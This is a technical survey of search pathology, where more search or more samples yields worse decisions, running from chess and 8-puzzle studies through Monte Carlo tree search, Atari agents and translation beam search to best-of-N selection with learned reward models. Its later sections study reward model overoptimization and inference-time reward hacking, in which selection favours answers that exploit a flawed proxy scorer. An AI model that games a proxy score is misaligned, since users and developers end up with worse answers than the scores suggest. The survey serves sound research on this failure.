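Kalah was the first real game in which researchers found a decline throughout play, provided that each position had enough possible moves. Players take the seeds from one pit and drop them one at a time into the pits that follow, trying to collect more than the opponent. In the experiment, games lasted a fixed number of moves, players could pass by choosing an empty pit, and nobody earned an extra turn. These rule changes gave every position the same number of possible moves, but they make the result weaker evidence about kalah as people play it.

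Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams (2007), members of the Ljubljana group, computed the true distance to the solution for all 181,440 solvable positions in *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle* and added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 moves. Looking five moves ahead led to more wrong moves than looking one move ahead if the evaluator had fewer than 10 distinct scores, and to fewer otherwise. They also invented variants of the puzzle with different sets of legal moves. Greater similarity between neighboring positions slightly reduced the harm from deeper search, but the number of legal moves had no clear effect, perhaps because the variants differed in many other ways.

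Gams, Luštrek and Kaluža (2008), in *Patologija končno razložena?* ("Pathology finally explained?"), cite an analysis of more than 1,000 chess games from world championship matches, in which about 6% to 8% of positions were pathological. In the 8-puzzle, roughly as many positions favored shallow search as deep search, and in many others depth made no difference. Even so, a program that always searches deeply comes out ahead if its gains outweigh its losses, as they do in ordinary chess.

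### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search scores a move by averaging the results it finds below that move, instead of taking the highest or lowest. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that this method can also make worse decisions when it searches more.

In one family of constructed games, every position is a forced win for one side. A player with a forced win always has one move guaranteed to keep it, and each other move loses it with probability γ, called the critical rate. When γ is 0, all of the winning player's moves keep the win, and when γ is 1, only one does.

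When γ is 1, averaging hides the difference between good and bad moves. The next table compares a winning move with a losing one in a game with two moves per position. It gives the share of positions below each move that are forced wins for the player choosing the move.

| Levels below the move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
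| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% | 3.1 points |

The difference halves at each level. In general, it is multiplied by 1 − γ(1 − 1/b) per level, where b is the number of moves, so it shrinks faster when the critical rate is high and there are many moves. Even with a perfect evaluator, a search that spreads evenly over the tree soon takes most of its average from deep levels, where the two moves look nearly the same.

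Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that a search of N positions declines in this way at γ = 1 if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), which is about 330 for a search of 100 positions. This constant controls how evenly the search spreads its visits. In their experiments, the decline often appeared at much lower values of c. They generated 500 games for each setting and ran the search for 10 to 100,000 iterations. At γ = 1, more search reduced accuracy with every exploration constant, number of moves and evaluator they tried. At γ = 0.9, the decline was clearest with many moves and a high exploration constant, and at γ = 0.5 it almost disappeared.

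Nguyen and Ramanujan used the chess engine Stockfish to judge which moves keep a win, and found a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled. However, the rate varies widely over a chess game, whereas the constructed games keep γ constant. The researchers left open whether Monte Carlo tree search gets worse with more search in any real game. In Pearl's game, which they could test only at small sizes, they found little or no decline.

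Minimax also got worse with depth in the constructed games, most clearly when γ was at least 0.7, even though the evaluator had a fine scale. The evaluator drew its scores from the distribution of Stockfish's scores for won or lost chess positions and used the same distributions at every depth, so deep positions were no easier to judge than shallow ones. This fits Luštrek's explanation that deeper search helps because clear wins and losses become more common further down the tree, since a fine scale alone does not make them more common.

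### Tracking the error during search

Error-minimizing minimax, which Wilson and colleagues proposed in 2009, estimates how likely each backed-up value is to be wrong. At every position, it compares this estimate with the error rate of evaluating the position directly and keeps the more reliable value.

In their example, player 1 chooses between positions B and C, and player 2 has two replies to each. The evaluator is wrong 10% of the time. Both replies to B look like wins for player 1, so B does too, but this conclusion has a 19% chance of error because it is wrong if either evaluation is wrong. Evaluating B directly gives the same answer with a 10% chance of error, so the method uses the direct evaluation. One of the replies to C looks like a win for player 2, so C looks like a loss for player 1. The method keeps this search result because its chance of error is 9%, lower than the 10% for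 direct evaluation. Player 1's position looks won because of B, and the chance that this is wrong is 10% × 91%, or 9.1%. Ordinary minimax would have a 17.3% chance of error.

Wilson and colleagues compared their method, error-minimizing minimax, with minimax and with the product rule, which treats scores as probabilities of winning and multiplies them. On 10,000 instances of Pearl's game with an evaluator that was wrong 10% of the time, only error-minimizing minimax avoided a decline. With an evaluator based on the share of winning squares, the product rule did slightly better. Zuckerman and colleagues later raised the error rate to 20%. At a search depth of 7, error-minimizing minimax made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax, although its accuracy fell slightly between depths 7 and 9. It also beat minimax at every depth tested in simplified kalah.

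Ordinary game programs use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect the minimax value. Error-minimizing minimax has to visit those branches to calculate their errors, so it searches less deeply in the same amount of time. Both methods searched to the same depth in the kalah games, so the results do not reflect this disadvantage. The error formulas also assume that mistakes are independent. A real evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow it, so agreement among its evaluations of those positions is weaker evidence than the formulas assume.

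### Which factors matter most

In the simulations that Gams and colleagues reviewed, similarity and granularity both strongly reduced the harm from deeper search. The number of moves had a smaller effect on whether search hurt, but it magnified both gains and losses. Tavčar (2012) found in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search* that similarity had the largest effect of the three in one-player trees. The factors depend on one another, so no single number of moves or scores separates games where deeper search helps from those where it hurts.

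| Factor | Deeper search tends to help when | Deeper search tends to hurt when |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of values and errors | neighboring positions have similar values, or errors shift all options alike | values and errors are independent from one position to the next |
| Branching | each position has few moves | each position has many moves |
| Granularity | the evaluator has many distinct scores for the number of moves | the evaluator has only a few distinct scores |
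| Early certain endings | the search reaches wins and losses that it can score exactly | every score at the search limit is an estimate |
| Change of error with depth | the evaluator misjudges deeper positions much less often | the evaluator misjudges positions about equally often at every depth |

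## 1993 to 2021: search without an opponent

### What a maximum does to noisy scores

A language model has no opponent and chooses every step itself, so the value of a partial answer is the highest score among the answers that continue it. Finding a route or solving a puzzle works the same way, so one-player search is a closer model of language-model search than chess is. Chess search takes the minimum score on the opponent's turns, which pulls inflated scores back down, while one-player search takes the maximum at every level.

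Suppose each position has two moves and a true value of 0. The scorer's errors at the bottom of the tree are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the average score that reaches the top.

| Levels searched | Positions scored | One player | Two players taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.03 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.77 | −0.17 |

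The average swings up and down with two players, as in the "manic-depressive" programs that Nau described, but only rises with one. All the positions are equally good, so the whole 1.77 is overestimation from selection. With 1,000 positions, the overestimation would be 3.24.

Researchers found this bias early in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. A common method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value by adding the reward that follows it to the highest estimate among the next actions. In *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thrun and Schwartz (1993) identified the resulting overestimation as a main cause of failure when Q-learning was combined with neural networks and similar approximators.

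The bias can also build up, because each inflated estimate feeds into the next. With two actions that are always worth 0, fresh noise of standard deviation 1 at every update, and future value discounted by 10% per step, the inflation settles at about 5.1, nine times the 0.56 from a single choice. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning.

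Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse, a name James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced in 2006. In their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, someone estimates the values of three alternatives that are all worth 0. If the estimates have noise of standard deviation 1, the highest is 0.85 too high on average, so anyone who acts on it should expect to be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected *The Optimizer's Curse* by replacing some faulty simulation results, but kept the finding that the disappointment is smaller when the true values differ more.

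### When inflation changes the choice

Inflated scores don't necessarily lead to worse choices. If all the options are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the program picks. More search can even improve the choice while it inflates the scores. Suppose move A is worth 1, move B is worth 0, and every position below a move has the same true value as the move. If the program scores one position below each move, with noise of standard deviation 1, it picks A 76% of the time. If it scores 16 positions below each move and compares the highest scores, both scores are about 1.77 too high on average, but it picks A 91% of the time.

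The result reverses if the scorer is exact below A and noisy only below B. With one position below each move, search picks B, the worse move, 16% of the time. That rises to 50% with four positions and 94% with 16. Search does harm here because it inflates the worse move's score more than the better move's. This can happen because the scores below the worse move are noisier, or because more of its continuations have a chance of scoring highest.

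### Puzzles and game maps

In 2003, Vadim Bulitko and colleagues reported the first search pathology in a one-player problem, using a small artificial tree. Scores in such problems are usually estimated costs, so the search picks the lowest one, as in the rook endgame. In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search* (2005), Luštrek calculated that the program chose the wrong first move 46.1% of the time when it looked one level ahead and 48.6% when it looked two levels ahead.

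The better move in this tree led to one good continuation and a much worse one. The other move led to two continuations of nearly equal cost, so it had two realistic chances of getting a low estimate. When Luštrek gave the better move a second good continuation, the error at two levels fell to 42.6%.

Bulitko also found a decline in the 8-puzzle when a neural network estimated the distance to the solution, an early case with a learned scorer. In the 8-puzzle too, the decline is worse when there are few distinct scores. Tavčar describes how this happens in one-player trees. Once every first move leads to at least one position with the top score, all the moves tie. If 10% of positions receive the top score, 81% of moves lead to at least one such position when the search looks at 16 positions below each move, and 99.9% do when it looks at 64.

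In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko (2008) ran a more practical test, using 1,000 path-finding problems on five maps from a commercial role-playing game, with look-ahead depths from 1 to 10 moves. The program searched to the set depth, walked to the most promising place at the edge of the searched area, and then searched again. It first estimated distances as if there were no obstacles, then raised those estimates as it learned more about the map.

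In 92.8% of the problems, adding a level of search made the route longer at least once. This is a lenient test, because each problem gave nine opportunities. In a test of single decisions from every position on the maps, an extra level of search turned a correct move into a wrong one in only 3.9% of positions.

Much of the difference came from how the program used its searches:

- **Committing to a long stretch.** A deep search came with a long walk before the next search. When the program searched again before every move, the share of problems with a decline fell from 92.8% to 39.8%. The routes also became 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above 1, although the program had to examine up to 4.5 times as many positions per problem.
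- **Learning along the way.** Shallow searches made the program revisit places more often, so it corrected more of its estimates there. When the researchers judged moves without these corrections, the share of problems in which the error rate rose with depth fell from 93.7% to 70.4%.
- **The route itself.** The program tended to pass through slightly more troublesome positions than a random sample would contain. This made only a small difference.

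A fourth cause was that the program's distance estimates were optimistic, meaning they never exceeded the true distances. Suppose three places are all 10 moves from the goal. Optimistic estimates might be 9, 7 and 4, and the search would pick the 4, the least accurate. Pessimistic estimates with errors of the same size would be 11, 13 and 16, and the search would pick the 11, the most accurate. Looking at more places therefore makes the winning estimate worse when the estimates are optimistic and better when they are pessimistic.

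*Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* (Kiesel, Burns and Ruml, 2015) later found that planning after each action and correcting the bias in the estimates could each improve performance in tasks inspired by video games.

### Optimistic or pessimistic estimates

Optimistic estimates guarantee an optimal route only if the search, like A*, continues to the goal. Researchers disagreed about whether optimism helps a search that stops early. In Luštrek's experiments on 100,000 random trees, the most effective protection was consistency, here meaning that the estimated total cost never falls along a path. Sadikov and Bratko, however, reported in 2006 that pessimistic estimates outperformed equally accurate optimistic ones in the 8-puzzle.

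| Study | Problem | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Luštrek | Random trees | Optimism reduced the decline when estimates were consistent and errors were based on a Gaussian distribution; otherwise it made little difference |
| Sadikov and Bratko | 8-puzzle | Pessimistic estimates worked better |
| Piltaver and colleagues | 8-puzzle with Gaussian or uniform errors | Pessimistic estimates gave the least decline, optimistic ones the most |
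| Luštrek and Bulitko | Game maps | Pessimistic estimates gave slightly fewer problems with a decline, but more problems with repeated declines |

On the game maps, 86.2% of problems still showed a decline with pessimistic estimates, compared with 92.8% before. Problems in which at least four of the nine increases in depth made the route longer rose from 18% to about 55% of the total. Yet the routes were 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter, so the program performed much better overall even though searching deeper often made its routes longer. Luštrek and Bulitko built these estimates from the true distances, which a real program would not know.

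The evidence from actual puzzles and maps favors pessimism, but none of these studies explained why the random trees behaved differently. Higher scores are better for a reward model, so a pessimistic one sometimes underrates an answer but never overrates one.

### Learned values in Atari games

In the path-finding study, look-ahead hurt for several reasons at once. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of a learned scorer. They took Rainbow agents, which play Atari games at a superhuman level, and added a tree search without further training. The search used the game emulator, so it predicted every future screen and reward correctly. Only the values at the ends of the branches were estimates, made by the agent's own network.

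The search lowered scores in many games, sometimes to the level of random play. The largest drop came from looking just one move ahead. At one point in Breakout, where the player slides a paddle to hit a falling ball, the agent's direct estimates correctly favored moving left. But when the search scored the screens that would follow each of the four actions, the screen after "left" had the lowest value, so the search chose right.

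The low value was accurate because the agent was about to lose, but the values of the other screens were too high. The trained agent almost always moved left in such situations, so its network had little training data on what follows the other actions. Search took the agent into these unfamiliar situations and relied on the network's estimates there. In Breakout, the searching agent chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of situations. In Frostbite, which has 18 actions and where search did the most harm, the two agreed in 1.96%.

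Hallak and colleagues modeled this as noise with a small standard deviation below the agent's usual action and a larger one below all the others. With A actions and a search depth of d, the usual action has A^(d−1) positions below it, while the others together have A^d − A^(d−1). The other actions therefore usually have more chances at a high score, and their scores are noisier.

For example, with three actions and a depth of two, the search scores three positions below the usual action and six below the other two actions. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1 for the first group and 4 for the second, the highest score in the first group is about 0.85 too high and the highest in the second is about 5.1 too high. The researchers' correction subtracts the difference between these two errors, discounted for depth, from the scores of the other two actions.

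The method estimates the noise by comparing an action's direct value with its value after one step of look-ahead. A large difference indicates an unreliable value estimate. The search has already computed both numbers, so comparing them adds almost no computation.

Scores with the corrected search rose with depth in the games tested. At depth four, they often more than doubled, and in BeamRider they reached about five times the original agent's score. In Asteroids, though, ordinary search did as well as corrected search. The researchers also multiplied the correction by a tuned constant, so the formula alone did not produce all of these gains.

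They then trained new agents that used tree search from the start. These agents needed no correction because they learned from the situations their own searches led them into. After two days of training on the same hardware, the score in Space Invaders rose from 675 with a one-move search to 2,550 with a four-move search. The Breakout score also rose overall, from 385 to 620, although it dipped to 420 with a three-move search. The same kind of search that made a finished agent play worse could therefore help an agent that had learned its value estimates while using it.

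### Machine translation and the empty sentence

Machine translation research showed that more search can also make generated text worse. A neural translation model also writes one token at a time. The proxy score is the model's own probability for the whole translation, calculated by multiplying the tokens' probabilities, so no second model is involved. In translation, beam search prunes candidates after each token instead of after each reasoning step.

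Researchers usually measure true quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches a human translation. In older statistical systems, a wider beam usually raised both model scores and translation quality. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held for neural systems. Across eight language pairs, quality almost always fell beyond some beam width, ranging from 4 (Czech to English) to around 30 (English to Romanian). For English to Czech, BLEU peaked at 24.1 and dropped to 19.9 with a beam of 1,000. The main cause was that wider beams produced shorter translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the problem its nickname.

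Beam search can miss a model's most probable translation, however wide the beam. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search to find it. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 sentences from English into German.

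| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, including almost every one longer than 40 tokens, the model's most probable translation was empty. Ordinary beam search worked well partly because it failed to find the most probable translation. A larger model did better, but its most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

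The reason is that a translation's probability shrinks with its length. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) uses an average log-probability of −0.40 per token, or a probability of about 67%. A 20-token translation then has a total log-probability of −8.0. An empty translation contains only the end-of-sentence marker, which in this example has a log-probability of −8.94, or about 1 in 7,600. The 20-token translation is still more probable than the empty one, but a 23-token translation, with a total of −9.2, is less probable.

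The same work found that label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little probability for every wrong token, increased the share of empty translations in all four translation directions tested. Label smoothing lowers the probability of each token in an ordinary translation, and these reductions add up over a long sentence.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, trace the problem to how such models divide probability. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to 1, so if the model overrates a beginning, later words cannot lower the total probability of the outputs that start with it. Their example is the French phrase "un hélicoptère", translated one word at a time. With invented probabilities, suppose the model gives "a" 60% and "an" 40%. "A" can be followed by "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", which get 20%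 each if the split is equal. "An" can only be followed by "autogyro", which gets the full 40%, making "an autogyro" the most probable translation.

A search that keeps only the best first word drops "an" and avoids the mistake. Ending a sentence early has the same effect as choosing "an", because nothing can follow the end marker and lower the probability. In one sentence that Murray and Chiang examined, the empty translation ranked 622nd after the first step. A beam of 10 discards it immediately, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it long enough for the probabilities of the real translations to fall below its own.

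Their remedy adds a fixed reward for every word. The next table shows its effect on Russian-to-English translation.

| Beam width | BLEU, uncorrected | Length compared with the reference | BLEU, with a reward per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 90% | 26.5 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 86% | 26.6 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 81% | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 31% | 25.7 |

The reward removes most of the decline, but its best value depends on the beam width and the languages. Dividing each translation's score by its length worked about as well here.

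Wider beams can expose copying as well as short output. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that some training examples repeated the source sentence instead of translating it. An English-to-French model copied its input in 2.6% of cases with a beam of 1 and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) argues that a model can also be right about its data and still have a bad most-probable output. Suppose that one in 5,000 training translations is blank by mistake. An accurate model gives a blank output the same probability. But a long sentence has many acceptable translations, and each may be less probable than the blank. Exact search would then return the blank every time, even though sampling from the model would almost never produce it.

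Stahlberg and Byrne's fixed-length experiments show how much of the damage came from comparing long translations with short ones. On the roughly half of the test set where these slower searches finished, unrestricted exact search scored 27.2 BLEU and a beam of 10 scored 37.0. Exact search also scored 37.0 when restricted to translations as long as the beam's output, and 37.9 when restricted to the length of the human translation.

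## From 2021: best-of-N selection with learned reward models

### A verifier for school mathematics

In the translation experiments, the proxy score was the model's own probability. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a separate verifier to select answers on GSM8K, and performance fell as the number of samples per problem rose beyond 400. With 100 samples, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. The researchers used 100 samples by default because that captured most of the benefit.

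They suggested that accuracy declines because a large search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores very highly. In the invented example below, the generator solves a problem 20% of the time, and one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. The verifier ranks all other wrong solutions below the correct ones.

| Samples | At least one correct solution | At least one wrong solution that outscores it | Best-of-N is correct |
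|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 88% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 3% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| 400 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 3,200 | 100% | 96% | 4% |

After 30 samples, the search has almost certainly found a correct solution, so more samples mostly add risk. A real test set mixes easy and hard problems, so its curve bends more gently.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues rather than checking the reasoning closely. They also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples and about the top 30 of 3,200.

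### A larger model in place of human judges

Most requests to a language model have no answer key, and collecting enough human ratings to draw a precise curve is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" scorer, a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences. The experiment had four steps:

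1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold scorer rated both answers in each pair, and the researchers marked the higher-rated one as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences.
4. The language model wrote N new answers to each prompt, the proxy picked one, and the researchers recorded its proxy and gold scores.

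They could estimate the whole curve from one large pool of answers per prompt. A pool of four answers, for example, contains six pairs. The answer with the highest proxy score wins in three of those pairs, the next in two, and the third in one. The best-of-2 estimate is the average of their gold scores, weighted 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6.

As N grew, the average proxy score kept rising, while the average gold score rose and then fell. The researchers called this overoptimization. Scores on individual prompts were less regular. The table shows paraphrases of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

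| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confused remarks about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

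Best-of-10 found the usual answer, and larger searches replaced it with answers with higher proxy scores. The gold scorer also mistakenly rated the pothole above the sponge.

### Measuring distance from the original model

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the language model's own. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes an answer, averaged over the selected answers.

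For best-of-N, this depends only on N. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-N makes that answer N·u^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 2, the top answer becomes twice as likely, the middle one stays equally likely, and the bottom one is almost never chosen. The average of log u over the selected answers is −1/N, so

KL = log N + (N − 1)(−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N.

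The formula uses the natural logarithm, so the distance is in nats, and it assumes that no two answers get the same score. The distance is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 5.91 nats at N = 1,000, whether the scorer is good or bad.

With d as the square root of this distance, the average gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast further search erodes the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

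d = α/(2β).

The gold score peaks there at α²/(4β) above its starting value, and returns to the starting value at twice that d. (One chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

The next table uses invented coefficients, with α = 1 in both cases. Gold scores are in standard deviations above the average for a single sample.

| N | KL (nats) | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.5 |
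|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 | −0.52 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 | −1.84 |

Halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the height of the peak and moves it from about 6 samples to about 147. A decline can be easy to miss because distance grows slowly with N. With β = 0.25, the score would fall only 5% from its peak in an experiment that stopped at 1,000 samples.

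Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to N = 1,000. They then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000 and found them accurate. They did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rose almost linearly with d but bent slightly downward.

### Larger proxies and more training data

With the amount of training data fixed, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. β fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies tolerated more search. Changing the language model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

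More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons gave much better results.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold scorer had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each.

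The highest gold score that best-of-N reached grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation, and log M alone explained 99.0%. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, using 500 times as much data, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, would increase the gain by only 40%.

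Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which gold scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. At a KL distance of K, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2K). At N = 1,000 that limit is 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 that a perfect scorer would achieve. The training data also limit the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the data limit is the lower one, more search cannot raise the maximum possible gain. Collecting more comparisons therefore lets developers benefit from a larger search, but the benefit of each extra comparison shrinks quickly.

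A high proxy score does not show that a reward model is good at choosing answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in best-of-N selection, with N between 1 and 405. The answers selected using the standard model had the highest normalized proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores.

### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

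Developers can also use a reward model to train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, many small updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score again rose and fell, but along a different curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). In the experiments, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β was smaller for larger proxies.

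At equal KL distance, reinforcement learning gained less than best-of-N before the peak and lost less after it. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the original model writes, so its distance grows with log N. Reaching a distance of 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the previous one, and its distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that increase may not affect answer quality, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL distance to compare the two methods.

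The methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold peak. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their training settings.

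### When the gold scorer is wrong

The gold scorer is also a trained model, so these curves measure how well a small model imitates a larger one. They don't measure any difference between the gold scorer's ratings and what people want. Gao and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their work.

The proxies and the gold scorer also shared the GPT-3 design and may have shared some errors. If both overrated long answers, selecting for length would raise both scores without helping users. True quality could then peak earlier than the gold score does.

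The labels were also more consistent than human ones, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. Aouad and colleagues added noise that made labels more likely to be wrong when the two scores were close, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The highest gold score still grew with training data in much the same way, though the fit was less tight.

Other judges have produced similar results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to existing ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted those results well, but GPT-4 is also a model, so this is not a test against human judgment.

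### Current reward models and answer keys

Answer keys avoid the need for an unreliable gold scorer, but they limit the tests to questions with checkable answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a rise followed by a decline as characteristic of best-of-N, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that pattern on GSM8K. Other recent measurements are more mixed.

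In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Four reward models then scored the answers. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in best-of-N performance up to N = 256.

The same researchers examined existing pools of 32 answers per prompt, with scores from 13 reward models. The prompts covered competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and Python programming. All the clear declines were on MBPP+, the programming benchmark. The table compares them with two MATH-500 results.

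| Reward model | Benchmark | Best N | Largest N tested | Accuracy lost after the best N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 256 | 256 | None |
| Tulu-3 8B | MATH-500 | 64 | 256 | 0.5 points, within the margin of error |
| Eurus-RM-7B | MBPP+ | 2 | 32 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | MBPP+ | 1 | 32 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | MBPP+ | 1 | 32 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | MBPP+ | 1 | 32 | 17.1 points |

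For the last three models, picking a program at random would have been better than picking the one with the highest score. One of them has 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can still fail on a particular kind of task. The results that show no decline apply only up to the largest N tested, because a rare kind of wrong answer that scores very highly might not appear in 32 or even 256 samples.

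The format of the reward model's input can also matter. When Gui and colleagues gave Tulu-3 only the MATH-500 answers, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points at N = 256. When they hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, accuracy did not clearly decline. The missing question alone therefore does not explain the fall, and the changed format may have contributed.

Best-of-N still helps in many ordinary settings. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. In a set of 32 models and tasks, choosing among 64 answers with a Skywork reward model raised accuracy by an average of about 9 percentage points over a single sample. The five cases that their method predicted would benefit most gained 18 points on average. A gain at 64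 samples doesn't rule out a larger gain with fewer samples.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used much larger pools. They used six highly ranked reward models to score the 10,000 graded answers per problem that Brown and colleagues had collected. As N grew, accuracy kept rising in some settings, leveled off in others, and fell in others. Declines were especially common with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Correct answers had higher average scores than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, which gives wrong answers a better chance of having the highest score in a large sample.

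## What kind of scoring error makes the curve turn down

Ordinary random error in a reward model only slows the improvement from best-of-N as N grows. Quality falls only if the answers with the very highest scores are worse than answers with slightly lower scores.

### Ordinary noise only slows the gain

Suppose that true quality and proxy score are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and call their correlation r. An answer's quality is then

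quality = r × score + remainder,

where the remainder averages zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-N selects on the score alone, so the remainder still averages zero in the selected answers. Their expected quality is therefore r times the expected highest score among N answers.

| N | Expected highest score | Expected quality, r = 0.7 | Expected quality, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
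| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.70 | 1.16 |

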